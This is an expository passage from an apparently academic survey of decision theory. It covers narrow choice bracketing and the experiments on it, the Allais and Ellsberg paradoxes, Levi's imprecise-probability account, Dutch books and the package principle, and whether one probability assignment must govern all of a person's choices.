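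Few people have constant absolute risk aversion, since they would then judge a $1,000 bet the same way whether they were poor or millionaires. With constant absolute risk aversion, a hundred independent copies of a bet are also worth exactly a hundred times as much as one, so anyone who refuses one should refuse all hundred. Ellis and Freeman recount that a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused a bet but offered to take a hundred like it.

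The exception also requires the gambles to be independent. Suppose Ana has constant absolute risk aversion, with *r* equal to 0.02 per dollar, and thinks rain has a probability of exactly 0.5. One ticket pays $10 if it rains and another pays $10 if it stays dry. She values each at about $4.75, so she refuses both at $4.90 each. Together they would have cost $9.80 and paid $10 for certain. Refusing both tickets is the same mistake as refusing both G1 and G2, but here she makes it because she ignores how each ticket removes the other's risk.

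*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends these results to people who consider some of their problems together and others apart. If the gambles can be related, any such grouping can lead to dominated choices, and only considering all the problems together rules them out. If the gambles are independent, people with constant absolute risk aversion avoid dominated choices however they group the problems.

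### How common narrow bracketing is

Rabin and Weizsäcker gave Tversky and Kahneman's problem to 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Some made two separate decisions, and others chose directly among the four packages. The small stakes were £2.40, £7.50 and £10, so choosing A and D meant giving up 10p. The large stakes were a hundred times as high.

| Presentation and stakes | People | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D |
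|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, small, real money | 53 | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
| Separate, small, hypothetical | 44 | 16% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| Separate, large, hypothetical | 48 | 15% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| Combined, small, real money | 45 | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

With real money, the combined presentation reduced the share choosing the dominated package from 28% to 0%. Since the payoffs were the same, the separate presentation must have caused the mistake. The 28% is well below the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found with small real stakes. But the other 72% did not necessarily consider the decisions together, because someone who brackets narrowly and likes risk would choose B and D, and so avoid the dominated package.

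Rabin and Weizsäcker also ran a survey with a representative sample of Americans, using hypothetical sums of up to $2,500. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, 66% chose the dominated package when the decisions were separate and 6% when they were combined. In a new pair of decisions with less convenient numbers, the share fell from 40% to 3%.

A third pair gave a less clear result. People chose between nothing and an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500, and between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and accepting the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. This package is dominated by the opposite one, which gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Half of the respondents chose the dominated package when the decisions were separate, and 29% still chose it when they were combined. Rabin and Weizsäcker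 admit that they have no good explanation. Narrow bracketing seems to account for less than half of the mistakes in this pair.

From the survey, they estimate that 89% of people bracket narrowly. This figure comes from a statistical model that makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same underlying utility function. They avoid that assumption in another calculation, which compares two groups who faced the same sixteen packages, divided into decisions in different ways. People who compared whole packages should have chosen similarly in both groups, whatever their tastes, but the groups differed so much that such people could have made at most 33% of the choices. Skill at mathematics made little difference. Given the estimated preferences, the typical respondent could lose about $183 on a single pair of decisions.

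These experiments can show that someone is not considering her decisions together, but they cannot show that she is considering each one alone. Ellis and Freeman designed a test that can do both. In one of their experiments, 99 people divided tokens between assets that each paid out in one of two equally likely states. One decision had two parts:

- 10 tokens, each worth $1 in state 1 or $1.20 in state 2
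- 16 tokens, each worth $1 in state 1 or $1 in state 2

Someone who puts tokens on state 1 in the first part and on state 2 in the second wastes money. If she moved one token to state 2 in the first part and one to state 1 in the second, her payment in state 1 would stay the same and her payment in state 2 would rise by $0.20. Only 12 of the 99 people avoided this waste completely, and one more was a single token away from avoiding it.

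In another experiment, the same tokens paid two anonymous strangers instead of paying out in two states. A person who wants to treat the strangers equally might split the first part as evenly as possible, giving them $5 and $6, and then give them $8 each in the second, for totals of $13 and $14. She could instead get both of them $14 by giving all of the first part to one stranger and most of the second part to the other. In the third experiment, people shopped for imaginary fruit, which a known formula converted into money.

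Each person saw some of the same budgets both alone and as part of a larger decision, so Ellis and Freeman could check whether the rest of the decision affected what people chose. The table shows how many people's choices fitted each pattern throughout, allowing for two small errors.

| Experiment | People | Narrow bracketing | Considering both parts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 99 | 43 | 0 |
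| Strangers | 102 | 44 | 10 |
| Shopping | 101 | 40 | 15 |

Many people fitted neither pattern exactly. The published 2024 version of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* assigns each person to the pattern that describes them best, after adjusting for how many choices each pattern would allow. On this measure, 74% bracket narrowly, 13% consider the parts together and 6% are in between.

Carelessness only partly explains narrow bracketing. In online versions of the experiments, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts before choosing. More people did, but this barely changed how many treated the parts as one decision. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less from the two-part decisions than people who combined the parts.

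Narrow bracketing might be a reasonable preference instead of a mistake, since someone might care about each gain or loss as news, apart from its effect on her wealth. Rabin and Weizsäcker reply that this could justify judging gambles separately if their results arrived at different times, but in their experiments the results arrived together. Their case seems strong where the combined choices are dominated. It is weaker as a general argument against deciding separately, because people often have too many decisions to combine.

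### Choices that are best given each other

Ana can avoid narrow bracketing by judging each choice by its effect on the total, taking her other choices as given. But this is not always enough. Suppose she sets two switches, which pay her as follows:

| | Second switch up | Second switch down |
|---|---|---|
| First switch up | $10 | $0 |
| First switch down | $0 | $6 |

If either switch is down, she should put the other down too, because $6 is better than nothing. Each choice is best given the other, but together they pay $4 less than putting both switches up.

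The choices combine badly because utility is not additive. The value of moving one switch depends on the position of the other, even though nothing here is imprecise or uncertain. If utility were additive, Ana could improve any package that was not the best by changing one choice, but here she has to change two at once. If there were ten switches, paying $10 when all were up, $6 when all were down and nothing otherwise, she would have to change all ten to improve on all down.

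Uncertainty about her own behaviour can lead to the same result. If *q* is her probability that she will put the second switch up, putting the first one up is worth 10*q* dollars and putting it down is worth 6(1 − *q*). Up is better only if *q* is more than 3/8. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will put the second switch up, she maximises expected utility by putting the first one down. If she reasons the same way about the second, she gets $6.

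Ellis and Freeman call a similar pattern a "personal equilibrium", borrowing the idea of equilibrium from game theory. Two players who cannot communicate might end up with both switches down without either being at fault. Ana does not have that excuse because she controls both switches, and putting both up is the only option that maximises expected utility in the combined problem.

### Too many packages to compare

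Comparing whole packages would prevent all of these mistakes, but the number of packages grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Thirty decisions with two options each give sixty options to evaluate separately, but more than a billion packages.

Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, no method can avoid this difficulty in general. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that computers can check quickly but cannot find quickly. "Quickly" means that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed the conjecture. Suppose a person's choices always maximise expected utility, she can make them quickly, and she does not care which decision an outcome comes from. Then her utility must be additive, and her choices will look exactly like narrow bracketing.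 If she cares only about her total income, she must be indifferent to risk.

In one of his examples, someone orders several kinds of fruit but can eat only one piece before the rest spoils. For each kind, she chooses whether it will arrive on heads or on tails of a single coin toss. With two kinds, she should choose heads for one and tails for the other, so that she is certain to eat. If she considers each fruit alone, the two options look equally good, and she may choose heads for both and have only a 50% chance of eating.

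The coin could instead be a random draw from a long list of conditions, such as "apples are on setting 1 or pears are on setting 2". A fruit arrives if its setting matches the condition drawn, so she eats whenever her settings satisfy that condition. To have the best chance of eating, she must find the settings that satisfy as many conditions as possible. Computer scientists call this problem MAX 2-SAT, and if P ≠ NP, no method can always solve it quickly. Camara's proof builds a similar puzzle for every utility function that treats all the decisions alike but is not additive.

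The theorem is about making the best choice from every possible menu. Someone may still be able to find the best package in a particular menu, so the theorem does not excuse choosing A and D in Tversky and Kahneman's problem, which has only four packages. But it may help explain why people develop a habit of deciding separately and follow it even where combining the choices would be easy. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that people's effort and performance seem to vary with how hard a problem is to compute, although people do not appear to decide in advance how much effort to spend.

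Some interactions are easier to handle. Whether a person needs sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where she lives, so she can plan her purchases for each possible location and then choose a location. Camara shows that such methods stay quick if the interactions between decisions are limited enough. *Combinatorial Discrete Choice* describes a fast method for choices that either consistently reinforce or consistently substitute for one another, such as a multinational company's decisions about where to produce. The method can rule out many combinations of choices without calculating their value.

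When the interactions are more complicated, a person may do better by giving up the appearance of rationality. In the fruit example, suppose every condition mentions two different fruits. If she sets each fruit by tossing a coin, she fails to satisfy a given condition only when both settings are wrong, which has a probability of 1/4. She therefore has a 75% chance of eating, and the best possible settings could not give her more than 100%. Yet her choices would vary from one occasion to the next in a way that no utility function explains. Camara proves that, for many goals, no quick method can both guarantee some fixed fraction of the best result and always choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. (This result needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.)

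### Infinitely many choices

With infinitely many decisions, choices can combine badly even if each one is best whatever the person does elsewhere. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve decides which ones to take. She can stay in the Garden of Eden if she takes finitely many, but God expels her if she takes infinitely many. She wants as much of the apple as possible, but she cares far more about staying.

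Suppose the pieces are half of the apple, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and God expels Eve if she takes infinitely many of them. Her utility is the fraction of the apple that she eats, minus 1,000 if she is expelled. Taking any particular piece is better than leaving it, because one piece can't change whether she is expelled. If she takes finitely many others, she can stay either way, and if she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave either way. But if she takes every piece, her utility is −999.

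This could not happen with finitely many pieces. Starting from any package, Eve could add the missing pieces one at a time, improving her position at each step, so the package with every piece would be the best. With infinitely many pieces, she can keep improving her position this way but never reach the whole apple. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* traces the problem to the fact that the packages along the way approach a utility of 1, while the package at the limit is worth much less. There is also no best package for her to choose instead, since she could always add another piece to any finite number.

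Eve's utility is not additive, because of the penalty. If she cared only about how much apple she ate, taking every piece would be best. But infinitely many choices can cause trouble even with additive utility. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. For every whole number *k* from 1 upwards, Ana can accept a bet that loses $4^(*k* − 1) if the first head comes on toss *k* and wins three times as much if it comes on toss *k* + 1. The win is half as likely as the loss but three times as large, so every bet has a positive expected value. If she accepts them all, this is what happens:

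| First head | Bet she wins | Bet she loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | none | $1 | −$1 |
| Toss 2 | $3 | $4 | −$1 |
| Toss 3 | $12 | $16 | −$4 |
| Toss 4 | $48 | $64 | −$16 |

The pattern continues, so she loses money no matter when the first head comes. Any finite number of these bets has a positive expected total, in keeping with Schervish and colleagues' result that favourable bets never add up to a certain loss. That result assumes that the expected value of a total equals the sum of the expected values of its parts, which can fail for infinitely many bets. The two are still equal if the expected sizes of all the wins and losses add up to a finite amount, but here the stakes grow too fast for that.

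A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that vulnerability to a Dutch book, which philosophers often treat as a sign of irrationality, does not show irrationality when the number of bets is infinite. They think a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot commit to a plan in advance. If Eve could make such a commitment, she would settle for some large but finite number of pieces.

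Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence and points out that it would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Whoever is right, the puzzle depends on there being no last safe piece. If God expelled Eve for taking more than a million pieces, she would have a good reason to stop at a million.

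## When do several decision problems count as one?

Whether two decision problems should be judged as one depends first on how many of the choices a person will carry out. Take the rain ticket and the dry ticket again, at $0.55 each, with Ana's probability for rain between 0.4 and 0.6. A kiosk might offer her both tickets at once, or one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. It might also stock only one kind, so that Ana carries out only one of the two choices she has considered.

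Suppose she would buy each ticket she was offered. If she is offered both, together or in turn, she buys both and loses $0.10 whatever the weather. If the kiosk stocks only one kind, she buys a single ticket, which may win. She would still have bought either ticket, but nobody receives the combined payoff of the two bets, so the certain $0.10 loss does not occur.

Much of the evidence that people's choices fit no single quantization comes from hypothetical problems like these. An experimenter or a textbook writer asks people what they would choose from one pair of options, then from another. The two best-known examples come from the economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

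### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Ellsberg discusses both examples in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), his 1962 doctoral dissertation with an introduction by Levi. In Levi's version of Allais's problem, someone draws a ball from an urn of 10 red, 1 white and 89 blue balls. The first choice is between A1 and A2, and the second is between A3 and A4.

| Option | Red (10) | White (1) | Blue (89) |
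|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A2 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| A3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| A4 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people choose A1 and A4. To see whether any quantization fits both choices, give $0 a utility of 0 and $2,500,000 a utility of 1, and let *u* be the utility of $500,000. The expected utility of A1 minus that of A2 is

*u* − (0.10 + 0.89*u*) = 0.11*u* − 0.10

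and the expected utility of A4 minus that of A3 is

0.10 − 0.11*u*

One difference is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be positive. Both are zero if *u* is exactly 10/11, but then each pair is a tie, and a bonus of $1 on A2 and A3 would make A1 and A4 the wrong choices.

Ellsberg's problem does the same with unknown probabilities. The urn is the one from the earlier example with black in place of blue, so it holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are black or yellow. Let *b* be the probability of drawing black, which can again be anything from 0 to 2/3.

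| Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| E2 | $0 | $100 | $0 | 100*b* |
| E3 | $100 | $0 | $100 | 100 − 100*b* |
| E4 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Most people choose E1 over E2 and E4 over E3. If money stands in for utility, E1 is better than E2 only when *b* is below 1/3, and E4 is better than E3 only when *b* is above 1/3. Again, each choice is at least as good as its alternative only at *b* = 1/3, where both pairs are tied.

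In both examples, the two options in each pair pay the same amount on one colour. A1 and A2 both pay $500,000 on blue, while A3 and A4 both pay nothing on it. Apart from the payoffs on blue, the second pair is the same as the first. According to the *sure-thing principle*, a preference between two options should depend only on the events in which they differ (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022, states this formally). Someone who prefers A1 to A2 should therefore prefer A3 to A4.

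Ellsberg reported that students in the statistician Howard Raiffa's classes at Harvard Business School tended to choose E1 and E4. Some people change their minds when they learn that they have broken the principle, but many keep their original choices, as Ellsberg did.

### Levi's account

The permissive rule permits each of these choices taken singly. If *b* can be anything from 0 to 2/3, some quantizations make E1 best and others make E4 best. Likewise, if someone's utility for $500,000 is between 0.85 and 0.95, A1 is best at the top of that range and A4 at the bottom. Most people have never won half a million dollars, so they are unlikely to know its exact utility.

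Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, argues on this basis that a rational person can choose E1 from the first pair and E4 from the second, because he thinks she need not use the same distribution in two separate hypothetical choices. He also denies that she breaks the sure-thing principle. The principle is about preferences, and on his view she has no preference between E1 and E2, because neither has the higher expected utility under every permissible distribution. He instead rejects the assumption that she can rank all her options. Ellsberg, by contrast, thought that reasonable people could rank their options and that the sure-thing principle was the problem.

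Levi's account has the advantage of treating the two examples alike. Ellsberg's decision rule was for people who do not know the probabilities. The probabilities in Allais's urn are all known, so Ellsberg had to leave that problem open. Levi only has to move the imprecision from the probabilities to the utilities. In *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, Levi (1986) links both kinds of imprecision to a view about inquiry, on which people should suspend judgement about a disputed point until they have resolved it.

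Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. In his introduction to Ellsberg's book, Levi accepts that the choices break the sure-thing principle if preferring E1 to E2 means being prepared to choose E1, and not E2, from that pair. He thinks this definition is wrong when the expected utilities are imprecise.

A more serious objection is that the rule explains too little. It permits E2 and E3 just as it permits E1 and E4, yet most people choose E1 and E4. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) finds good reasons for representing Ellsberg's subjects with sets of probabilities, but points out that the sets alone do not explain why someone favours one option in each pair.

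Levi adds a second test in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice* (1982). When the permissive rule allows several options, a person may pick the one whose worst case is best. The result depends on what counts as a case. If each of the 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow balls is a case, the lowest expected value is $33.33 for E1, $0 for E2, $33.33 for E3 and $66.67 for E4, so the test selects E1 and E4. If the cases are instead the possible colours of the ball drawn, the worst case for all four options is $0, and the test selects none of them. Levi thinks that rationality does not settle how to divide up the cases, and that the division reflects a person's values.

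The flexibility helps him show that the usual choices can be rational, but it weakens the account as an explanation of why people make them. The account has the same difficulty with Allais's problem. A1 has a better worst case than A2, $500,000 rather than nothing. A3 and A4 can both pay nothing, so a person would have to compare the next-worst cases, as a fuller version of Levi's test allows. If the cases are the possible amounts of money, the next-worst is $500,000 for A3 and $2,500,000 for A4, which favours the usual choice. If the cases are the three colours, the next-worst is $500,000 for A3 and nothing for A4, which favours the unusual one.

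Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and preferences for hedging*, instead treat both patterns as real preferences. They describe a person who judges gambles with unknown odds by the worst of several probability assignments and distorts known odds pessimistically. They connect both habits to a single taste for hedging, which means combining gambles so that one offsets another.

### Facing both choices at once

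Levi recognises that the situation changes if someone faces both of Ellsberg's problems together, for example when one ball settles both bets and the person collects on each.

| Package | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E4 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| E2 and E3 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| E1 and E3 | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| E2 and E4 | $0 | $200 | $100 |

Levi correctly notes that all four packages pass the permissive rule in the combined problem, but this is only because they all have an expected value of $100 when *b* is exactly 1/3. E1 and E4 are not both best at any other value of *b*.

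The coincidence disappears if E2 and E3 each pay $1 more than before, whatever the colour. The permissive rule still allows E1 in its own problem if *b* can be as low as 0.32, and E4 in its own problem if *b* can be as high as 0.35. But E1 and E4 together pay $100 for certain, while E2 and E3 together now pay $102 for certain. Someone who faces both problems and makes the usual choices therefore gets $2 less than the other choices would have paid.

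The same is true of Allais's options. A1 and A4 together pay $3,000,000 if the ball is red and $500,000 otherwise, and so do A2 and A3. To see why this holds in general, suppose one option pays *x* and another pays *y* if some event happens, and both pay *c* if it does not. A second problem is the same except that both options pay *d* if the event does not happen. Choosing *x* in one problem and *y* in the other gives a total of *x* + *y* if the event happens and *c* + *d* if it does not, regardless of which problem *x* is chosen in. Whenever two choices conflict with the sure-thing principle in this way, a person who carried out both on a single event could swap them and lose nothing, and she should swap them if the alternatives paid any bonus.

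None of this counts against someone who only ever faces one of the problems. She collects the payoff from E1 or from E4, and the $102 is never available to her. To fault her, a critic needs a reason to think that what she would choose in each problem alone commits her to choosing the same when she faces both.

### The package principle

Dutch book arguments give a reason to count several decisions as one, or assume that such a reason exists. The standard argument is meant to show that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ben believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will stay dry. He accepts $0.60 as a fair price for a $1 ticket on either. A bookmaker can sell him both tickets for $1.20 and pay him back $1 whether or not it rains. The argument relies on the *package principle*, that a person who finds bets acceptable individually also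 finds them acceptable together.

The philosopher Frederic Schick attacked this principle in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). The value someone places on two things together need not equal the sum of the values he places on each alone. Ben may be willing to pay $0.60 for the rain ticket and, if he has no rain ticket, $0.60 for the dry one. But once he holds the rain ticket, adding the dry one would guarantee him $1, and he can see that $1.20 is too much to pay for that. So he refuses the second ticket, and the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit.

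One reply goes back to Frank Ramsey, who argued in 1926 that if a person's beliefs broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on how someone offered him the options. Holding both tickets is the same as holding a dollar. If Ben would pay $1.20 for the tickets separately but no more than $1 for them together, he is valuing the same thing in two ways. Schick answers that Ben never does pay $1.20 for them separately. Ben has one value for each ticket alone and another for the pair, and he is inconsistent only if the values have to add up.

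Another reply is that the tickets' values do add up when the stakes are small, because a few cents make no difference to how much Ben values a few more. That answers the worry that people care less about extra money as they get richer. But Ben's reason for not adding the values is that the two tickets cannot both win, which is true however small the stakes are. Even if utility is additive, the expected values of bets add up only for someone whose beliefs already obey the laws of probability, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

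Ana's case is clearer because each of her quantizations contains a proper probability assignment. The only question is whether the package principle holds for someone with many quantizations. That depends on whether the bets are required or merely permitted. A bet is *required* if it is better than refusal under every quantization, and *merely permitted* if it is at least as good as refusal under some quantizations and worse under others.

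Suppose that utility is additive and that taking one bet does not affect the others. Taking a required bet is the only best option in its own problem under every quantization. By the overlap test, it is therefore best under every quantization to take all the required bets, and never best to leave any out. This goes further than Schervish and colleagues' result that such bets never add up to a certain loss, because the permissive rule requires taking them all together.

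The proof does not carry over to merely permitted bets, because different bets may need different quantizations, as Ana's two tickets do.

So if utility is additive, the package principle is a theorem for bets an agent is required to accept and false for bets she is merely permitted to accept. Schick's objection is right about Ana's tickets, since she can find either one acceptable and both together unacceptable without changing her mind about the weather. A bookmaker also cannot exploit the prices at which she is required to buy. They are below $0.40 per ticket, so she would pay less than $0.80 for a guaranteed dollar.

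When utility is not additive, taking two bets can be a mistake even if rationality requires taking each one alone. Suppose Ana has $100 and needs $50 to get home. She can bet on two tosses of a fair coin, each of which wins her $40 or loses her $30. One bet has an expected gain of $5 and cannot leave her stranded. If she takes both, she has a 25% chance of losing both and having only $40 left. If being stranded is as bad for her as losing another $100, the two bets together are worth $10 − $25, or −$15. Schick's point holds here even though all her probabilities and utilities are exact.

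### Paying for one choice at random

Experimenters usually want several choices from each person, so they have to decide which of these situations to put people in. If they pay for every choice, people can use one bet to insure another. This can happen in Ellsberg's two-urn puzzle, which Gärdenfors and Sahlin started from. Suppose a subject bets on red from the mystery urn in one question and on green from the same urn in the next, and one ball settles both bets. One bet is sure to win, so she gets $100 for certain. Someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds would happily make both bets for an extra dollar, and the experimenter might conclude that she did not mind unknown odds.

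The usual remedy is to ask all the questions and then pay the subject for only one, drawn at random. She then cannot combine winnings from two bets or become richer partway through. If she treats each question as the one that will count, she should answer it as she would if she faced it alone.

She may instead treat the whole set as a single problem. Suppose she bets on red and on green from the mystery urn, and a coin toss decides which bet counts. She wins if the coin picks the bet that matches the ball's color, so she has exactly a 50% chance of $100 whatever the urn contains. She can still hedge when only one bet is paid at random, though the hedge now gives her known odds rather than a certain win.

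Raiffa used the same device against Ellsberg in 1961. He imagined two lotteries decided by a coin toss. The first gives E1 on heads and E4 on tails, and the second gives E2 on heads and E3 on tails. Someone who prefers E1 to E2 and E4 to E3 seems bound to prefer the first lottery, because it gives her what she prefers however the coin lands. Yet both lotteries offer an even chance of $100 for every colour of ball. Ellsberg agreed that the lotteries were equally good, but in effect denied that preferences between single bets settle a preference between plans that combine them. The toss leaves her with another gamble, and in E2 and E3 the odds of that gamble are unknown. When the coin and the ball are considered together, neither lottery does at least as well as the other in every case.

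Under the permissive rule, the effect of random payment is easy to work out. Let *w*ᵢ be the chance that the experimenter pays for choice *i*, and let *U*ᵢ be the expected utility of the option chosen there. The expected utility of the whole plan under a given quantization is

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

This is a sum with one term for each problem, even if the person's utility for money is not additive, because she never receives two payoffs at once. The overlap test therefore applies. If every choice has some chance of counting, a plan is best under a quantization only if each choice in it is also best under that quantization. With the $1 bonuses on E2 and E3, the plan of choosing E1 and E4 is not best under any quantization. The opposite plan pays $1 more for every outcome of the coin and the ball, once she matches heads in one plan with tails in the other where necessary.

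The hypothetical case from the start of this section is therefore less simple if chance decides which problem Ana will face. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the kiosk will stock the rain ticket or the dry one, at $0.55, and she plans to buy whichever it is. Whatever the weather, the plan gives her an even chance of gaining $0.45 or losing $0.55, an average loss of $0.05. If she judges the plan before the toss, it is worse under every quantization than refusing both tickets. If she waits for the toss and then considers the one ticket on sale, the permissive rule allows her to buy it. She holds at most one ticket either way, but the two choices belong to a single problem only before the toss.

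In *Abraham Wald's Complete Class Theorem and Knightian Uncertainty* (2017), Christoph Kuzmics considers an experimental subject who treats everything she faces as one problem, uses expected utility when the odds are known, and never picks a plan if another plan, possibly randomised, is better in every state. By Wald's theorem, which is related to Pearce's result about options that are never best, her plan is best under some exact assignment of probabilities. Her choices therefore look just like those of a person with precise probabilities, however much she dislikes unknown odds.

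Whether this matters in practice depends on how many subjects think this way. In *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (2022), Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li tested it with people who dislike unknown odds, and estimated that about half combined their choices into a single problem while the rest treated each choice alone. In Ellis and Freeman's experiments on narrow bracketing, a much smaller share, 13%, considered both parts together. The tasks differ, though, and noticing that red and green cover every possibility is easier than moving tokens between assets. If the estimate is roughly right, experiments that pay for one random choice may miss many people who would avoid the mystery urn if they had only one bet to make.

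In another paper from the same year, Baillon, Halevy and Li suggest randomly selecting the question that counts before people answer, without telling them which it is. A subject who notices the hedge can still use it. But they show that a subject who thinks of the question as already selected and the ball as not yet drawn has a reason to answer each question as if it were the only one.

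## Must one quantization govern all of a person's choices?

Suppose the kiosk sells both weather tickets at $0.55 each, and Ana has to decide about both at the same time. The permissive rule allows her to buy both if she applies it to each ticket separately, but not if she applies it to the combined problem. She needs a reason to apply the rule one way rather than the other.

### Levi's reasons for freedom

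In his discussion of Ellsberg's two pairs of bets, Levi writes that there is "not the slightest obligation" to optimise by the same distribution in both. His reason is that the person has no exact probability, rather than having one she cannot identify. Borrowing an image from Good, he compares her state of belief to a black box. On his view, the box contains the whole set of distributions, and none of them is the hidden true one, so she makes no mistake by using different ones in different problems. If the box held one exact distribution, the set would be a list of guesses about it, and she should use the same guess in every problem.

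Levi adds that people can knowingly be in this state. Someone may examine the evidence carefully and conclude that any exact number would be arbitrary. Requiring her to choose as though one number were correct means treating her conclusion as a lack of self-knowledge.

Levi's denial covers only hypothetical choices that the person would face one at a time. When she faces both together, he applies the permissive rule to whole packages, so a single quantization must govern both choices. He would let Ana plan to buy whichever ticket the kiosk stocked, but he would not let her buy both at the counter.

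Even for hypothetical choices, the permissive rule may require more than Levi thinks, as it did when a coin toss decided which ticket the kiosk would stock. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) generalise the point to anyone who is unsure which decision problem she will face and applies the rule to complete plans. If she thinks that which problem she will face is independent of the state of the world, a single probability assignment in her set must support every choice in her plan, except those for problems she is certain not to face.

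In one of Pettigrew and colleagues' examples, a person may be offered a choice between £10 for certain and £20 if X is true, or instead a choice between £10 for certain and £20 if X is false. If X is less than 50% likely, she should take the sure £10 in the first case and gamble in the second. If X is more than 50% likely, she should do the reverse. Planning to take the sure £10 in both cases is best only if X is exactly 50% likely. Pettigrew and colleagues concede that one might see no value in coordinating two choices when only one of them will ever be made.

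A related example suggests that there is some value in letting one quantization govern all of a person's choices. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) considers a bettor who will be offered a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, but who does not yet know its price. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £10, and her probability that the player will win ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. She could plan to toss a coin whenever the price falls between £4 and £6, where the permissive rule allows her to buy or refuse. Or she could plan to buy whenever the price is below £5. The fixed cut-off is worth 5p more on average, whichever probability in her range she uses to calculate it. She will see only one price, but before she sees it she has a reason to prefer the plan that follows a single probability.

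The unbeaten standard requires less coordination. With the $1 bonuses on E2 and E3, choosing E2 and E3 beats choosing E1 and E4 if the person is equally likely to face either of Ellsberg's pairs. If she has only a 10% chance of facing the first pair, no other plan beats choosing E1 and E4. Choosing E2 and E3 is then worth about $26 less if black has a probability of 2/3.

### Does the set already contain every reason?

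Weirich's argument for the permissive rule seems to leave no room for any further requirement. Apart from tie-breakers, a reason to pass over an option is a reason to prefer other options to it. If outcomes include everything the person cares about, including risk, a reason for preferring something must show up in her probabilities or utilities. That reason then removes from her set every quantization that supported the option. So if she has reflected as much as she should and the option is still best under some quantization, she has no remaining reason to reject it.

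The certain loss of $0.10 is a reason for Ana not to buy both tickets, and her set of quantizations already reflects it, since buying both is worse than refusing both under every quantization. The loss is not a reason against the rain ticket in particular. Such a reason would have to remove the quantizations on which rain has a probability of at least 0.55, and those should stay because she has learned nothing about the weather.

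Weirich's argument therefore covers packages as well as single options, as long as she is choosing between packages. It then implies that every package with a common quantization is permissible. But it does not settle whether she should apply it to each ticket or to the pair, which is the point in dispute. His advice to keep track of bets already made does not help her either, because she is deciding about both tickets at once and has not yet made any bets.

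The argument is also less useful for showing that a package is irrational. It supports the claim that an option is rational if it is best under some quantization, but not the converse, that an option is irrational if it is best under none. If every reason against a package has to be a reason to prefer another, it is hard to see what counts against a package when Ana prefers no single alternative to it.

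### What a certain loss proves

The case for a common quantization is clearest when the choices concern identical tickets. Suppose two sellers stand side by side, each offering Ana one ticket that pays $1 if it rains. One charges $0.55 and the other $0.45. If each choice is judged separately, she may buy the expensive ticket, because the probability of rain could be 0.6, and refuse the cheap one, because the probability could also be 0.4. She would then have paid $0.10 more than she needed to for one ticket, which no opinion about the weather could justify.

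One reply is that the permissive rule permits such losses but never requires them. Pettigrew lists this among the standard defences and traces it to Seidenfeld. In Pettigrew's tennis example, a person is offered a bet on each player, and each bet costs £1 and pays £3 if that player wins. Taking both gains her £1 whoever wins. The maximin rule can require her to decline both, whereas the permissive rule and the unbeaten standard at most allow her to.

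This is a fair defence of the rule, since someone can follow it without ever losing money for certain. But it doesn't cover the person who uses both permissions and does lose money. Ana could see both prices and could have bought the cheaper ticket. A theory of rationality that permits each of her choices and adds nothing further fails to rule out an obvious mistake. At a minimum, it should forbid dominated packages when the person has all the decisions in front of her. It should also forbid a package if some other package is better under every quantization, because she prefers the other one even if it could turn out worse.

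### When no other package is definitely better

Ana can avoid every beaten package and still make choices that have no common quantization. This happens if she cannot randomise and refuses both the bundle of ten tickets on H and the single ticket against it. Her choices are then irrational under the permissive rule applied to packages, but not under a rule that excludes only beaten packages.

If her set is a list of guesses about an exact probability of H hidden in the black box, then she must have made a mistake, because some other package would have been better whatever that probability is. Levi denies that there is a hidden probability, so he cannot use this argument. The view of belief that lets her use different quantizations in separate problems therefore also removes the simplest reason for requiring a common one in the combined problem.

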